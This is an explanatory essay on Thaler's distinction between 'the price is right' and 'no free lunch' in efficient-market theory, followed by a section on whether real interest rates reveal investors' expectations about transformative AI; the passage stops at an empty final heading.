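# Thaler's two claims about efficient markets: "the price is right" and "no free lunch"

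## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

The efficient-market hypothesis is that asset prices reflect all available information. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave it its standard statement in 1970. His colleague Richard Thaler, who won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics for work on how people depart from the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, splits the hypothesis into two claims. "The price is right" is the claim that an asset's price equals its fundamental value, meaning what its future payments are worth today. "No free lunch" is the claim that nobody can reliably earn excess returns, meaning returns above what is normal for the risk taken. Thaler thinks that prices are often wrong but that the market is still very hard to beat.

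The split matters to anyone who reads a price as evidence about the world, including the economists who have argued over whether long-term interest rates reveal when AI will transform the economy. (The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning are unrelated.)

In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz quote Fama's definition from his 1970 essay: "A market in which prices always 'fully reflect' available information is called 'efficient.'" Competition among traders produces this efficiency. If some signal shows that an asset will be worth more later than it costs now, traders buy it until the price has caught up. After that, only news can move the price, and since nobody can foresee news, price changes should be unpredictable.

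Fama agrees with Thaler that the hypothesis makes a claim about value, although the definition mentions information and not value. In a debate between them filmed for Chicago Booth Review, the moderator asked whether the hypothesis means that a price is right at any particular moment, and Fama replied that this is "the statement of the hypothesis". He added that it is a model, so not completely true, but a good approximation for almost every purpose.

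### Fundamental value

Suppose investors expect an asset to pay D₁ in one year, D₂ in two years, and so on. Its fundamental value, which many authors call intrinsic value, is

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where r is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for bearing the asset's risk. An asset that will pay $5 in one year and $105 in two is worth

- at r = 5%: 5/1.05 + 105/1.05² = 4.76 + 95.24 = $100.00
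- at r = 8%: 5/1.08 + 105/1.08² = 4.63 + 90.02 = $94.65

A share has no last payment, so its value is far more sensitive to assumptions. If dividends grow forever at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to V = D₁/(r − g). If next year's dividend D₁ is $4 and the discount rate r is 8%, the share is worth $100 when g is 4% and $200 when g is 6%. Careful analysts could easily disagree by two percentage points about a company's long-run growth.

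Fischer Black, who helped invent the standard formula for pricing options, said that one might call a market efficient if its prices were right within a factor of two. Thaler repeated the remark in a conference talk, transcribed in CFA Institute's *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), and called it "a pretty generous grading curve". Black died in the 1990s, but Thaler thought he might have agreed to a factor of three if he had seen the NASDAQ index fall from about 5,000 to 1,300.

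### How Thaler has put the claims

According to the book-summary publisher Shortform, Thaler's memoir *Misbehaving* (2015) presents the efficient market hypothesis as two claims, that markets always price securities accurately and that nobody can consistently beat them. Thaler accepts the second claim but denies that prices always match intrinsic value. Laurence Siegel, who reviewed the book for Advisor Perspectives (2015) and thought it too hard on conventional economics, agreed that no logical reader could finish it still believing that prices reflect fundamental value always and everywhere. That is a modest concession, since a single clear exception is enough to disprove "always and everywhere", and it is harder to determine how often prices are wrong and by how much.

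Thaler was already distinguishing the two claims before the book, in an October 2002 debate at the Wharton business school with Burton Malkiel, the Princeton economist who wrote *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Thaler spoke of a "No Free Lunch Theorem" and a "Price Is Right Theorem", and conceded that the first was largely true.

The financial crisis reinforced Thaler's judgments of both claims. He told *The Economist* in 2009 that "no free lunch" had if anything grown stronger, because some investment strategies had turned out "riskier than they look", so returns that had seemed like free lunches were compensation for hidden risk (quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *What Is the Efficient Market Hypothesis?*, 2009). In a *Financial Times* article that year, excerpted in Time, Thaler counted three enormous price distortions in recent memory, the earliest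 in Japanese property, and estimated that they had wasted trillions of dollars' worth of resources. But he wrote that financial markets were still the best way to allocate capital.

In his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges*, Thaler (2018) defines "no free lunch" as the claim that one cannot predict share prices and earn excess returns "except by bearing more risk", and "the price is right" as the claim that prices equal intrinsic value, "somehow defined". In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, an article drawn from the 2025 edition of *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas (2025) drop the qualification about risk. They write that nobody, however smart, can beat the market over any extended period, and call this "at least approximately true". Taken literally, the newer version is too strong. The 2018 wording is better because it allows for an investor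 who accepts more risk than the market and should therefore expect to beat it on average.

In the 2017 talk, Thaler gave "no free lunch" an A-minus rather than an A, to allow for his own investment firm, which tries to profit from other investors' mistakes. He did not grade "the price is right", but he called it the more important half because economies rely on security prices to direct resources. Thaler does not want to discard the efficient market hypothesis. He told Morningstar Magazine (2017) that it would be true in a world of "econs", the flawless calculators of economic theory, and that a finance course should teach it as a model of how the world ought to be. He sees a problem when people in charge believe it, and his example was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank and assumed that bubbles in asset prices could not happen.

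### Why the one claim does not prove the other

If every price were right, nobody could earn an excess return from public information. Someone who pays V for an asset can expect to earn exactly r, the normal reward for its risk, and public information can't improve on that because V already reflects all of it. A reliable free lunch therefore shows that some price is wrong.

Malkiel, at Wharton, argued in the opposite direction. He said that if prices systematically strayed from rational estimates of value, professionals, who have every incentive to outperform the market, would do so, but mostly they do not. Thaler replied that this is a fallacy because prices may be unpredictable and still "be very wrong". Robert Shiller, whose book *Irrational Exuberance* had disputed the share prices of the internet boom, called the confusion "one of the most remarkable errors in the history of economic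 thought".

In the Chicago debate, the moderator suggested that an efficient market should produce unpredictable prices. Thaler replied, "Unpredictable doesn't mean rational," and gave the example of his two-year-old granddaughter, who runs around like crazy. He said no rational model could predict what she will do next, but nobody would conclude from this that she is maximising anything except "whatever she calls fun".

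The share described above is worth $100 and pays a $4 dividend that grows at 4% a year. If fashion keeps its price at $200 for good, a buyer at that price receives a 2% dividend yield plus 4% growth, or 6% a year instead of the normal 8%. The price is wrong by $100, yet returns fall short by only two percentage points a year. If the share's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, an observer would need about 400 years of data before the average shortfall reached two standard errors. Cochrane and Moskowitz, who defend the hypothesis, acknowledge that a small, persistent anomaly in expected returns "can add up to a large difference in price".

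Even when a pricing error is common knowledge, there may be no way to profit from it. Thaler's example is racetrack betting, where horses at odds of 100 to 1 win only about one race in 400, so the odds overstate their chances roughly fourfold. Anyone can look this up and bet on favourites instead, but the track keeps 17% of the money staked, and the mispricing is too small to cover that cut.

So Malkiel's inference holds only if pricing errors leave profits that professionals can recognise and collect. They sometimes do, but that depends on trading conditions and has to be established market by market.

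The stock-market crash of October 1987 shows why it is useful to separate the two claims. According to Cochrane and Moskowitz, people who cite the size of a crash as proof of inefficiency do not know what the word means, since under the hypothesis nobody should be able to see a crash coming. This is a sound defence of "no free lunch", but it does not answer the argument in *Misbehaving*, which is about whether the price was right. Share prices at Monday's close were more than 25% below those of the previous Thursday, and Thaler doubts that both sets of prices can have been rational measures of value when so little had happened in between. Fama replied that people were talking about a coming recession. The recession never arrived, so the fall was a mistake in retrospect, but he said that "in hindsight, every price is wrong".

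### The price as the best available forecast

Fama's remark about hindsight is fair. Fundamental value is itself a forecast, so a price can be right without matching what the asset eventually pays. People also easily mistake Thaler's claim for a weaker one, that the price is the best forecast available but probably not exact. Fama came close to this weaker claim in 1965, when he wrote that the price in an efficient market is "a good estimate" of intrinsic value (quoted in an article hosted by AgManager).

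The weaker claim requires only that no other public method does reliably better than the price. If investors collectively misjudge a new technology, and nobody can reliably tell whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic, the price is wrong but still the best available forecast. Black's factor of two is compatible with this claim, but not with Thaler's stricter one.

The difficulty of beating the market doesn't establish even the weaker claim that prices are the best available forecasts of value. *Learning to live with not-so-efficient markets*, an essay on the website of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, sets out the usual argument that if nobody can predict prices, current prices are the best estimate. Strictly, though, unpredictable price changes make today's price the best forecast of tomorrow's *price*, give or take a normal return. Both prices could be far from value.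 At the racetrack, a table of past results forecasts the winners better than the odds do, but betting on it doesn't make money. If prices are right, they are the best available forecasts, and if they are the best available forecasts, there is no free lunch. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Defenders of efficient markets have drawn a similar distinction. In *Rational Markets*, Rubinstein (2001) calls a market rational if its prices are what they would be if every investor were rational, and "minimally rational" if its prices fail that test but still offer no abnormal profits. Thaler's two verdicts together describe something very like a minimally rational market.

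### The joint-hypothesis problem

In the 1970 essay, Fama identified an obstacle to testing either of Thaler's claims. A test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to determine the right price. If the test fails, either the prices or the model may be wrong.

Suppose an asset will pay $100 in a boom and $50 in a slump, the two are equally likely, and interest is zero. Its average payoff is $75, but it sells for $70. One explanation is that investors know the odds but value a dollar more in a slump, when they are short of money. If they count a boom dollar as 80 cents and a slump dollar as $1.20, the asset is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 50 = $70. The price is then right, and the extra $5 that buyers make on average is the normal reward for risk. Another explanation is that investors value all dollars equally but are too pessimistic, and put the chance of a slump at 60%.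 The asset is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = $70 to them, the price is wrong, and the same $5 is an excess return. Both explanations fit the price, so the price alone can't be used to choose between them. Cochrane and Moskowitz make the general point that probabilities and discount factors always enter the price multiplied together, so some model "will 'explain' any price". They ask anyone who claims that a price is wrong to name the models of risk they find plausible and check that none would generate a large enough premium.

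Thaler met the problem early, in work with Werner De Bondt, then a graduate student. They ranked shares on the New York Stock Exchange by their returns over three to five years and followed the most extreme winners and losers. In the five-year version, past losers beat the market by a cumulative 46% over the next five years, while past winners lagged it by 19%. That looks like a free lunch, unless the losers were riskier. They were less risky than the winners by the standard measure of the day, which gauges how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Efficient-market economists answered that this measure missed some of the risk. Decades later, in the Chicago debate, Fama still held that cheap, unpopular "value" shares earn more because they carry more risk. Thaler had looked hard for the extra risk without finding it. Both men accepted that nobody could prove the point.

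"The price is right" is even harder to test, because the tester also has to forecast the asset's payments for decades ahead. Shiller reported in 1981 that share prices swing far more than later dividends would justify. Siegel was not fully convinced, since investors in the 1930s had reason to expect permanently slow growth, and by the formula above a small change in expected growth changes a price a lot. Fama objected to Shiller's constant discount rate because, in his view, investors become much more averse to risk in bad times.

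Thaler concedes that evidence of this kind cannot settle the matter, and that "the price is right" was long thought to be untestable. But the claim can be tested by comparing two assets with claims on the same payments, such as certain investment funds and the shares they hold, or the technology company 3Com and its subsidiary Palm. Any correct model of risk must give both assets the same value, so if their prices differ by more than the cost of trading, at least one price is wrong.

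## How can prices be wrong when the market is so hard to beat?

Thaler's best evidence against "the price is right" comes from a few pairs of assets with claims on the same payments.

### Cases in which value can be checked

A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of shares, which trade like any company's, so their price can differ from the value of what the fund owns. One such fund has the ticker CUBA, although it owned nothing in Cuba, where it could not legally invest. In the debate filmed for Chicago Booth Review, Thaler said it traded for years at 10–15% less than its holdings were worth. Then President Obama announced that he meant to relax relations with Cuba, and the price jumped to a 70% premium. Investors who could have bought $100 of cruise lines and Mexican companies for about $90 one day paid $170 the next. By Thaler's account, the premium took a year to disappear. Management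 fees reduce what shareholders will receive, so they can justify a discount but not a premium.

The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell agreed in 1907 to merge their interests on a 60/40 basis, but their shares continued to trade separately. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been 1.5 times Shell's. Thaler (1999), in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, reported that the price ratio had deviated from this by more than 35%, and that taxes and trading costs could not explain the gap. Malkiel objected at Wharton that the two shares came under different national regulators. Different regulators might justify a steady gap, but this one varied and had closed by 2001.

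The most famous case is Palm, which made hand-held computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at roughly 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought 3Com was thus buying Palm as well, plus everything else 3Com owned. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, did the subtraction at the first day's closing prices:

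- Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97
- price of one 3Com share: $81.81
- implied value of the rest of 3Com: 81.81 − 144.97 = −$63.16 a share

Across all of 3Com's shares, this comes to about −$22 billion, for a profitable business that held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days. Lamont and Thaler looked for similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found 18. In six of them, all in technology, share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company.

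In the Chicago debate, Fama accepted that such cases exist but called them "curiosity items rather than evidence". Thaler answered that they are the few cases in which anyone can test whether price equals intrinsic value, and that if prices are wrong even here, they deserve less trust where value is harder to judge. The two had argued before about whether these cases were signs of wider mispricing or the only examples of it.

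Palm alone would not settle that argument, because its shares were unusually hard to bet against. Lamont and Thaler acknowledge that most shares, especially those of large companies, are easier to bet against. Royal Dutch and Shell are stronger evidence because they were enormous companies, hedge funds could and did bet on the gap, and their charter set the correct ratio. If prices there could be off by a third, errors of that size are possible in a share whose value depends on guesses about decades of growth. A handful of striking cases can't establish how common such errors are.

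### Crashes and bubbles

Most assets have no identical asset to compare their price with, which makes the argument less clear. Thaler cites the whole week of the October 1987 crash as evidence against rational pricing, because it had three of the largest daily falls in history and two of the largest rises, with little news except the turmoil itself. Fama replies, as he did to Shiller, that investors demand a higher return in bad times.

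This could account for a large fall. The share from the earlier example, with a $4 dividend growing at 4% a year, is worth $100 if investors require a return of 8%. If they require 9.33%, it is worth 4/(0.0933 − 0.04) = $75. So a lasting rise of one and a third percentage points would produce a 25% crash. It is harder to believe that the required return rose and fell several times within five days. But nobody measured investors' aversion to risk that week, and Fama said it is "terribly difficult" to define how much variation would be too much to be rational.

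Thaler also showed a graph of American house prices. They had long stood at about 20 times yearly rents, rose far above that after 2000, and came down again after the financial crisis. Fama replied that the graph stopped too soon, because prices had since returned to their peak, and asked which part was supposed to be the bubble. In his view, people identify bubbles in hindsight. He would accept the term only if someone could predict when a bubble would end, and he said no one had done this with a statistical test.

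Thaler agreed that data like these can't prove anything. But Fama requires a bubble to have a predictable end, and anyone who could predict the end could profit from it. A bubble by this definition must therefore violate "no free lunch", which leaves out prices that are wrong but unpredictable.

Fama gives more weight to systematic evidence, and some of it troubles him. After a company announces its earnings, the share price moves quickly but takes a few more days to adjust fully. He called this a sign of inefficiency, although the delay is too small to make money from. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months, gives him "the biggest problems of all". The returns from momentum might be a reward for risk, but the risk would have to change too quickly for him to capture in any model. For Fama the question is how inefficient markets are,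 so he is closer to Thaler than their disagreement over anecdotes suggests.

### The record of professional investors

Michael Jensen, one of Fama's first students, wrote a thesis in the 1960s on whether mutual funds beat their benchmarks. According to Thaler, Jensen found that on average they did not, after fees. Researchers have updated the work many times since, with much the same result.

The best-known scorecard of actively managed funds now comes from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company has an interest in the result because it earns money from funds that track its indices. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) finds only three years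 in the scorecard's 25 when a majority of such funds beat the index.

Over longer periods the figures are worse. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* cites S&P's finding that 95% of American share funds trailed a broad index over the 20 years to 2025. S&P counts every fund that closed or merged as a failure, even if it was ahead at the time, and Ganti attributes most of the 20-year failures in one large category to such funds. Morningstar (2026) compares active funds with the average index fund of the same type, which investors could have bought instead. Just over 40% of active funds survived and beat that average in the year to June 2026. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, only 5% did so over ten years.

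These results are weaker evidence about prices than they look. Investors together own the whole market, so their average return before fees must equal the market's, whether prices are right or wrong. Professionals as a group can beat the market only if amateurs trail it, and fees then reduce the professionals' returns. But fees don't fully explain the results. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* covers accounts run for large institutions, and 67% of those invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees.

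Whether the same managers keep winning is more informative. If results were pure luck, a fund in the top half one year would have a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of staying there for each of the next four. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 4.5% of top-half large-company funds did so. Some managers may still have skill, but an investor could not have identified them by checking which funds were in the top half in 2021.

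Thaler thought the best chances of beating the market were in small firms and less-developed countries, while Fama said tests had ruled this out. In the first half of 2026 only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index, which supports Thaler's view, but six months is a very short time. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* found no category in which most funds beat their index over the 15 years to 2024.

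### What stops traders from closing a gap

Traders can sometimes profit by correcting a wrong price. Thaler and Imas describe how the investor Benjamin Graham noticed in 1923 that the chemical company DuPont had a market value about equal to that of its stake in General Motors, although DuPont also owned other valuable businesses. Graham bought DuPont shares, bet against General Motors, and made a profit when DuPont rose.

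Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that in practice a trade like this nearly always needs money and usually carries risk, although textbooks describe it as riskless and requiring no money.

The trader must also be able to sell the overpriced asset short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. The trader gains if the price has fallen by then. In the first days after Palm's sale, most of the brokers and institutions that held its shares had agreed not to lend them. Malkiel told the Wharton audience that he had tried to sell Palm short but could not borrow any shares, Knowledge at Wharton reported. Traders who later found shares paid as much as 35% a year to borrow them, by one estimate Lamont and Thaler cited, and lenders could demand the shares back at any moment. Lamont and Thaler concluded that the episode was consistent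 with "no free lunch" but not with "the price is right".

In *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (2024), Cherkes, Jones and Spatt use the lending fees to defend both prices. The owner of a traded Palm share could earn fees by lending it, but 3Com could not lend the Palm shares it held. In their example, a Palm share that trades at $100 and will earn $28 in fees before the hand-over is worth only $72 when 3Com holds it. When they use option prices to value 3Com's holding this way, the rest of 3Com always has a positive value. They add that the hand-over might never have happened, citing a study of 84 cases in which a parent company appeared to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of those cases, the prices never converged.

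This explains well why 3Com was so cheap relative to Palm, but not why Palm was so expensive. Every Palm share had a final owner who did not lend it out and so earned no fees. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these owners doubted that the hand-over would go ahead. But Lamont and Thaler found a cheaper way to own Palm that did not depend on the hand-over. On March 17, a combination of options that would pay the same as a Palm share in November cost 23% less than the share. Lending fees also cannot show that a price is right. Lamont and Thaler imagine a share that will pay $1 tomorrow and that a confused investor buys for $2. Another investor could sensibly buy such a share for $2 and lend it for a $1 fee, but could just as sensibly pay $200 if the fee were $199.

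A trader who can sell the asset may still run out of money. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. The prices must meet when the contracts expire, so a profit of 5,000 marks looks certain. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who can't pay this margin call has to close the position at a loss, just when the gap has widened to 10,000 marks and a new bet on it would earn twice as much.

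Most specialists in such trades manage other people's money, which makes matters worse. Clients who see a loss can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money. Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example, restated here in millions of dollars. An asset is worth $100 million, but pessimistic investors would push its price down to $70 million. Specialists invest all $20 million they have, which raises the price to $90 million. Then the pessimism deepens, and without the specialists the price would fall to $60 million. If clients restored the specialists' funds to $20 million, the price would be $80 million. Instead, trading losses and withdrawals leave the specialists with only $16.4 million, and the price falls to $76.4 million. They now own less of the asset, although the return from waiting for the price to recover has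 risen from 11% to 31%.

A year after the article appeared, something very similar happened to Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that had bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short. In August 1998, the gap between the two shares was unusually wide, so the fund might have wanted to increase its bet, but heavy losses elsewhere forced it to reduce the bet instead. The fund collapsed that year, and the prices came back into line in 2001.

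Many professional investors never bet against shares they think are overpriced. In the spring of 1999 Thaler asked professional investors what five leading internet shares were worth, and the median answer was half the market price. Yet according to a study that Lamont and Thaler cite, only about 30% of mutual funds had permission to sell short, and only 2% did.

### A gap that closes slowly

Even with patient clients and shares that cost nothing to borrow, there may be very little to gain. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $150, and half the gap, measured in logarithms, closes in ten years. Leaving dividends aside, a short seller who holds a fairly priced share of similar risk as a hedge can expect to gain:

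- whole gap: ln(150/100) = 0.405
- part that closes in ten years: 0.405/2 = 0.203
- gain per year: 0.203/10 = 0.020, or about 2%

As with the permanently overpriced share described earlier, a yearly effect of 2% with a standard deviation of 20% takes about 400 years to distinguish from luck. The average over T years has a standard error of 20%/√T, which takes 400 years to fall to 1%, half the size of the effect. Over the first ten years, a short seller has more than a one-in-three chance of losing money, and a borrowing fee of 2% a year would cancel the expected gain. In that time the overpricing falls only from 50% to 22%.

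A trader who found forty such shares whose prices moved independently could collect 400 years' worth of evidence in a decade. This doesn't help if the general level of share prices or interest rates is wrong, because that error affects all the bets together.

Slow correction also weakens one of Fama's arguments in the Chicago debate. He said that large temporary errors in prices would later reverse, so price changes over long periods would vary less than short-term changes imply. He added that tests find no sign of this. Such tests are good at detecting errors that reverse within months, but errors that take ten years to shrink by half are much harder to detect because a century of prices contains only ten separate decades.

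## If bond prices are right, what do they say about AI timelines?

Suppose "the price is right" holds at least for government bonds. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so investors know in advance what the payments will buy and don't have to guess at dividends. The price of such a bond implies the yearly return that investors require above inflation, which is the real interest rate. If the price is right, so is this rate, and it should reflect everything investors know about the economy of the next 30 years.

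In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rate to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They argued that real rates would be high if investors expected such AI soon. Long-term real rates were low, so either investors did not expect it for decades or the market was badly wrong. The three leaned towards trusting the market.

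### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

The argument rests on the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in macroeconomics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they may not live to see it. The term σ measures how much they dislike being poor in one year and rich in another.

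With σ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Suppose people expect to consume 30% more next year. A dollar will then be worth only 1/1.30, or 77 cents, in today's terms, and impatience of 1% reduces this a little further. They will lend a dollar only if they get back 1.30 × 1.01 = $1.31. The rule gives the same answer:

- growth of 2%: r = 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%
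- growth of 30%: r = 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%

Growth of 30% a year is what Chow and colleagues assume would follow from aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want.

The possibility that unaligned AI will kill everyone raises interest rates through ρ. If people see a 50% chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expect the same income as now, someone who borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead before the loan is due. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment is $10 again. People who expect either riches or extinction have less reason to save, so loans become scarce and the rate rises.

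### The model's numbers

Chow and colleagues quantify this using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In their version, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, for a cumulative chance of about 45% by 2043. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that economic growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

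Without transformative AI, the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%. With Cotra's forecast it is 5.9%. Other forecasts give these results:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The rate is only 5.9%, even though growth of 30% implies 31%, because almost all of the bond's value comes from futures in which AI has not arrived. Under Cotra's forecast, the chance that AI does not arrive within 30 years is 0.98⁸ × 0.97⁶ × 0.96¹⁶ = 0.37. If AI always caused extinction, the bond would be worth something only in those futures, and the rate would be 1.028 × (1/0.37)^(1/30) − 1 = 6.3%. If AI always caused rapid growth, the rate would be 5.8%, because people who had become that rich would hardly value another dollar. So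 the rate depends heavily on when AI arrives but very little on whether it turns out well.

The actual 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, which is 1.2 points below the model's figure even without AI. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's simplicity. It leaves out, for example, the money people save in case of bad times. They therefore rely on the differences between forecasts and not on the levels. That is reasonable, but the gap is too large for the model to detect a 10% chance by 2043, which would add only half a point. The model is much better at ruling out an even chance within ten years, which would add 6.5 points. That increase would be unmistakable, since no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%.

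### Does expected growth raise rates in practice?

Earlier research had mostly found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, attribute this to the way economists measured real rates. The usual method subtracts a statistical model's forecast of inflation, based on past inflation, from the rate on an ordinary bond. In September 2023, such a model would have used the latest American inflation figure, 3.7%, as its forecast for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

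They used inflation-linked bonds instead, which need no inflation forecast. For a larger sample of 89 countries, they took ordinary ten-year rates and subtracted professional inflation forecasts and an allowance for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and they rose when those expectations rose. Higher real rates also preceded faster growth over the next ten years. To test whether growth expectations cause rates to change, they looked at surges in valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unconnected with the bond market, and found that rates rose then too.

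The growth finding remains in later revisions of the paper. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, last revised July 2026) describes the June 2026 version as showing that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where expected growth is higher and where growth is higher afterwards.

This is good evidence that the Ramsey rule works for ordinary differences in growth of a few percentage points. Growth of 30% is so far outside the data that the rule could easily fail there. There are no comparable data for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at people who learned that they would have longer or shorter lives than they had expected. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30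 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't involve interest rates.

### Models in which rates stay low

Even if bond prices are correct, inferring AI timelines from them requires a model of how AI affects interest rates, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again. Economists have proposed several models in which AI doesn't raise rates.

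Uncertainty is one reason interest rates might not rise even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. When growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v, where v is the variance of growth. The last term is negative because people who fear a bad outcome save more. Suppose σ = 1 and AI adds three points to expected growth, but also raises the standard deviation of growth from almost nothing to about 25%. The two effects then cancel, so the rate doesn't change.

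Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that two kinds of growth would leave rates unchanged. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable to them however rich they become. If people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

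Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, went further in a 2026 paper by building a model in which AI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to more than 20%.

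Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and live mainly on wages, which AI could reduce. If they expect their own consumption to fall by 1% a year, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 1% + 1 × (−1%) = 0%, however fast the whole economy grows.

Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains in the 2023 post and thought they mattered less. In their view, asset prices roughly reflect the wishes of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its desire to spend some of that wealth early should have the most influence on prices. Maresca's result therefore holds only if something stops the future winners from borrowing heavily against their gains. Such borrowing is difficult because nobody knows for certain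 who the winners will be and lenders want security, but whether these obstacles are large enough is an open question.

According to Maresca's abstract, the effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. If that is right, a low 30-year yield is compatible with almost any timeline.

Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave nearly the opposite result. The model assumes that AI will replace all human labour, and that the income from this labour will go to households in proportion to the capital they own on the day AI arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital before that day. A bond gives its owner no claim on the future income, so it has to pay a much higher rate to attract buyers. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this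 competition. AI favours the owners of capital in both of Maresca's models, but their safe rates differ by at least ten percentage points.

### How yields respond to new AI models

Since theory allows yields to move in either direction on AI news, Andrews and Farboodi measured how they moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

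Thirty dates is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved the bond market in those years. To see how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. After adjusting for the number of maturities they tested, they estimated a probability of about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for a window of 30.

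They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first 17, and for these the fall was statistically significant in both windows.

This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. If the rule holds with σ = 2, the average release must have lowered the annual growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, this comes to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. It is hard to believe that investors revised their views so far in this direction while forecasters were becoming more impressed with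 AI.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large, and they consider other explanations. One is Maresca's 2026 mechanism. Another is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save more of their income than others and put some of it into safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. This explanation fits the data less well, because the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the releases.

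*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around releases of these models and fell by roughly as much around releases of closed models. Across all 47 releases in the sample, the net effect was close to zero.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence supports this, though Björkegren's result casts some doubt on it. But inferring a timeline from the level of interest rates requires knowing whether rates rise or fall as transformative AI approaches, and on that point the evidence so far goes against the 2023 model.

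### Why did real rates rise to 3%?

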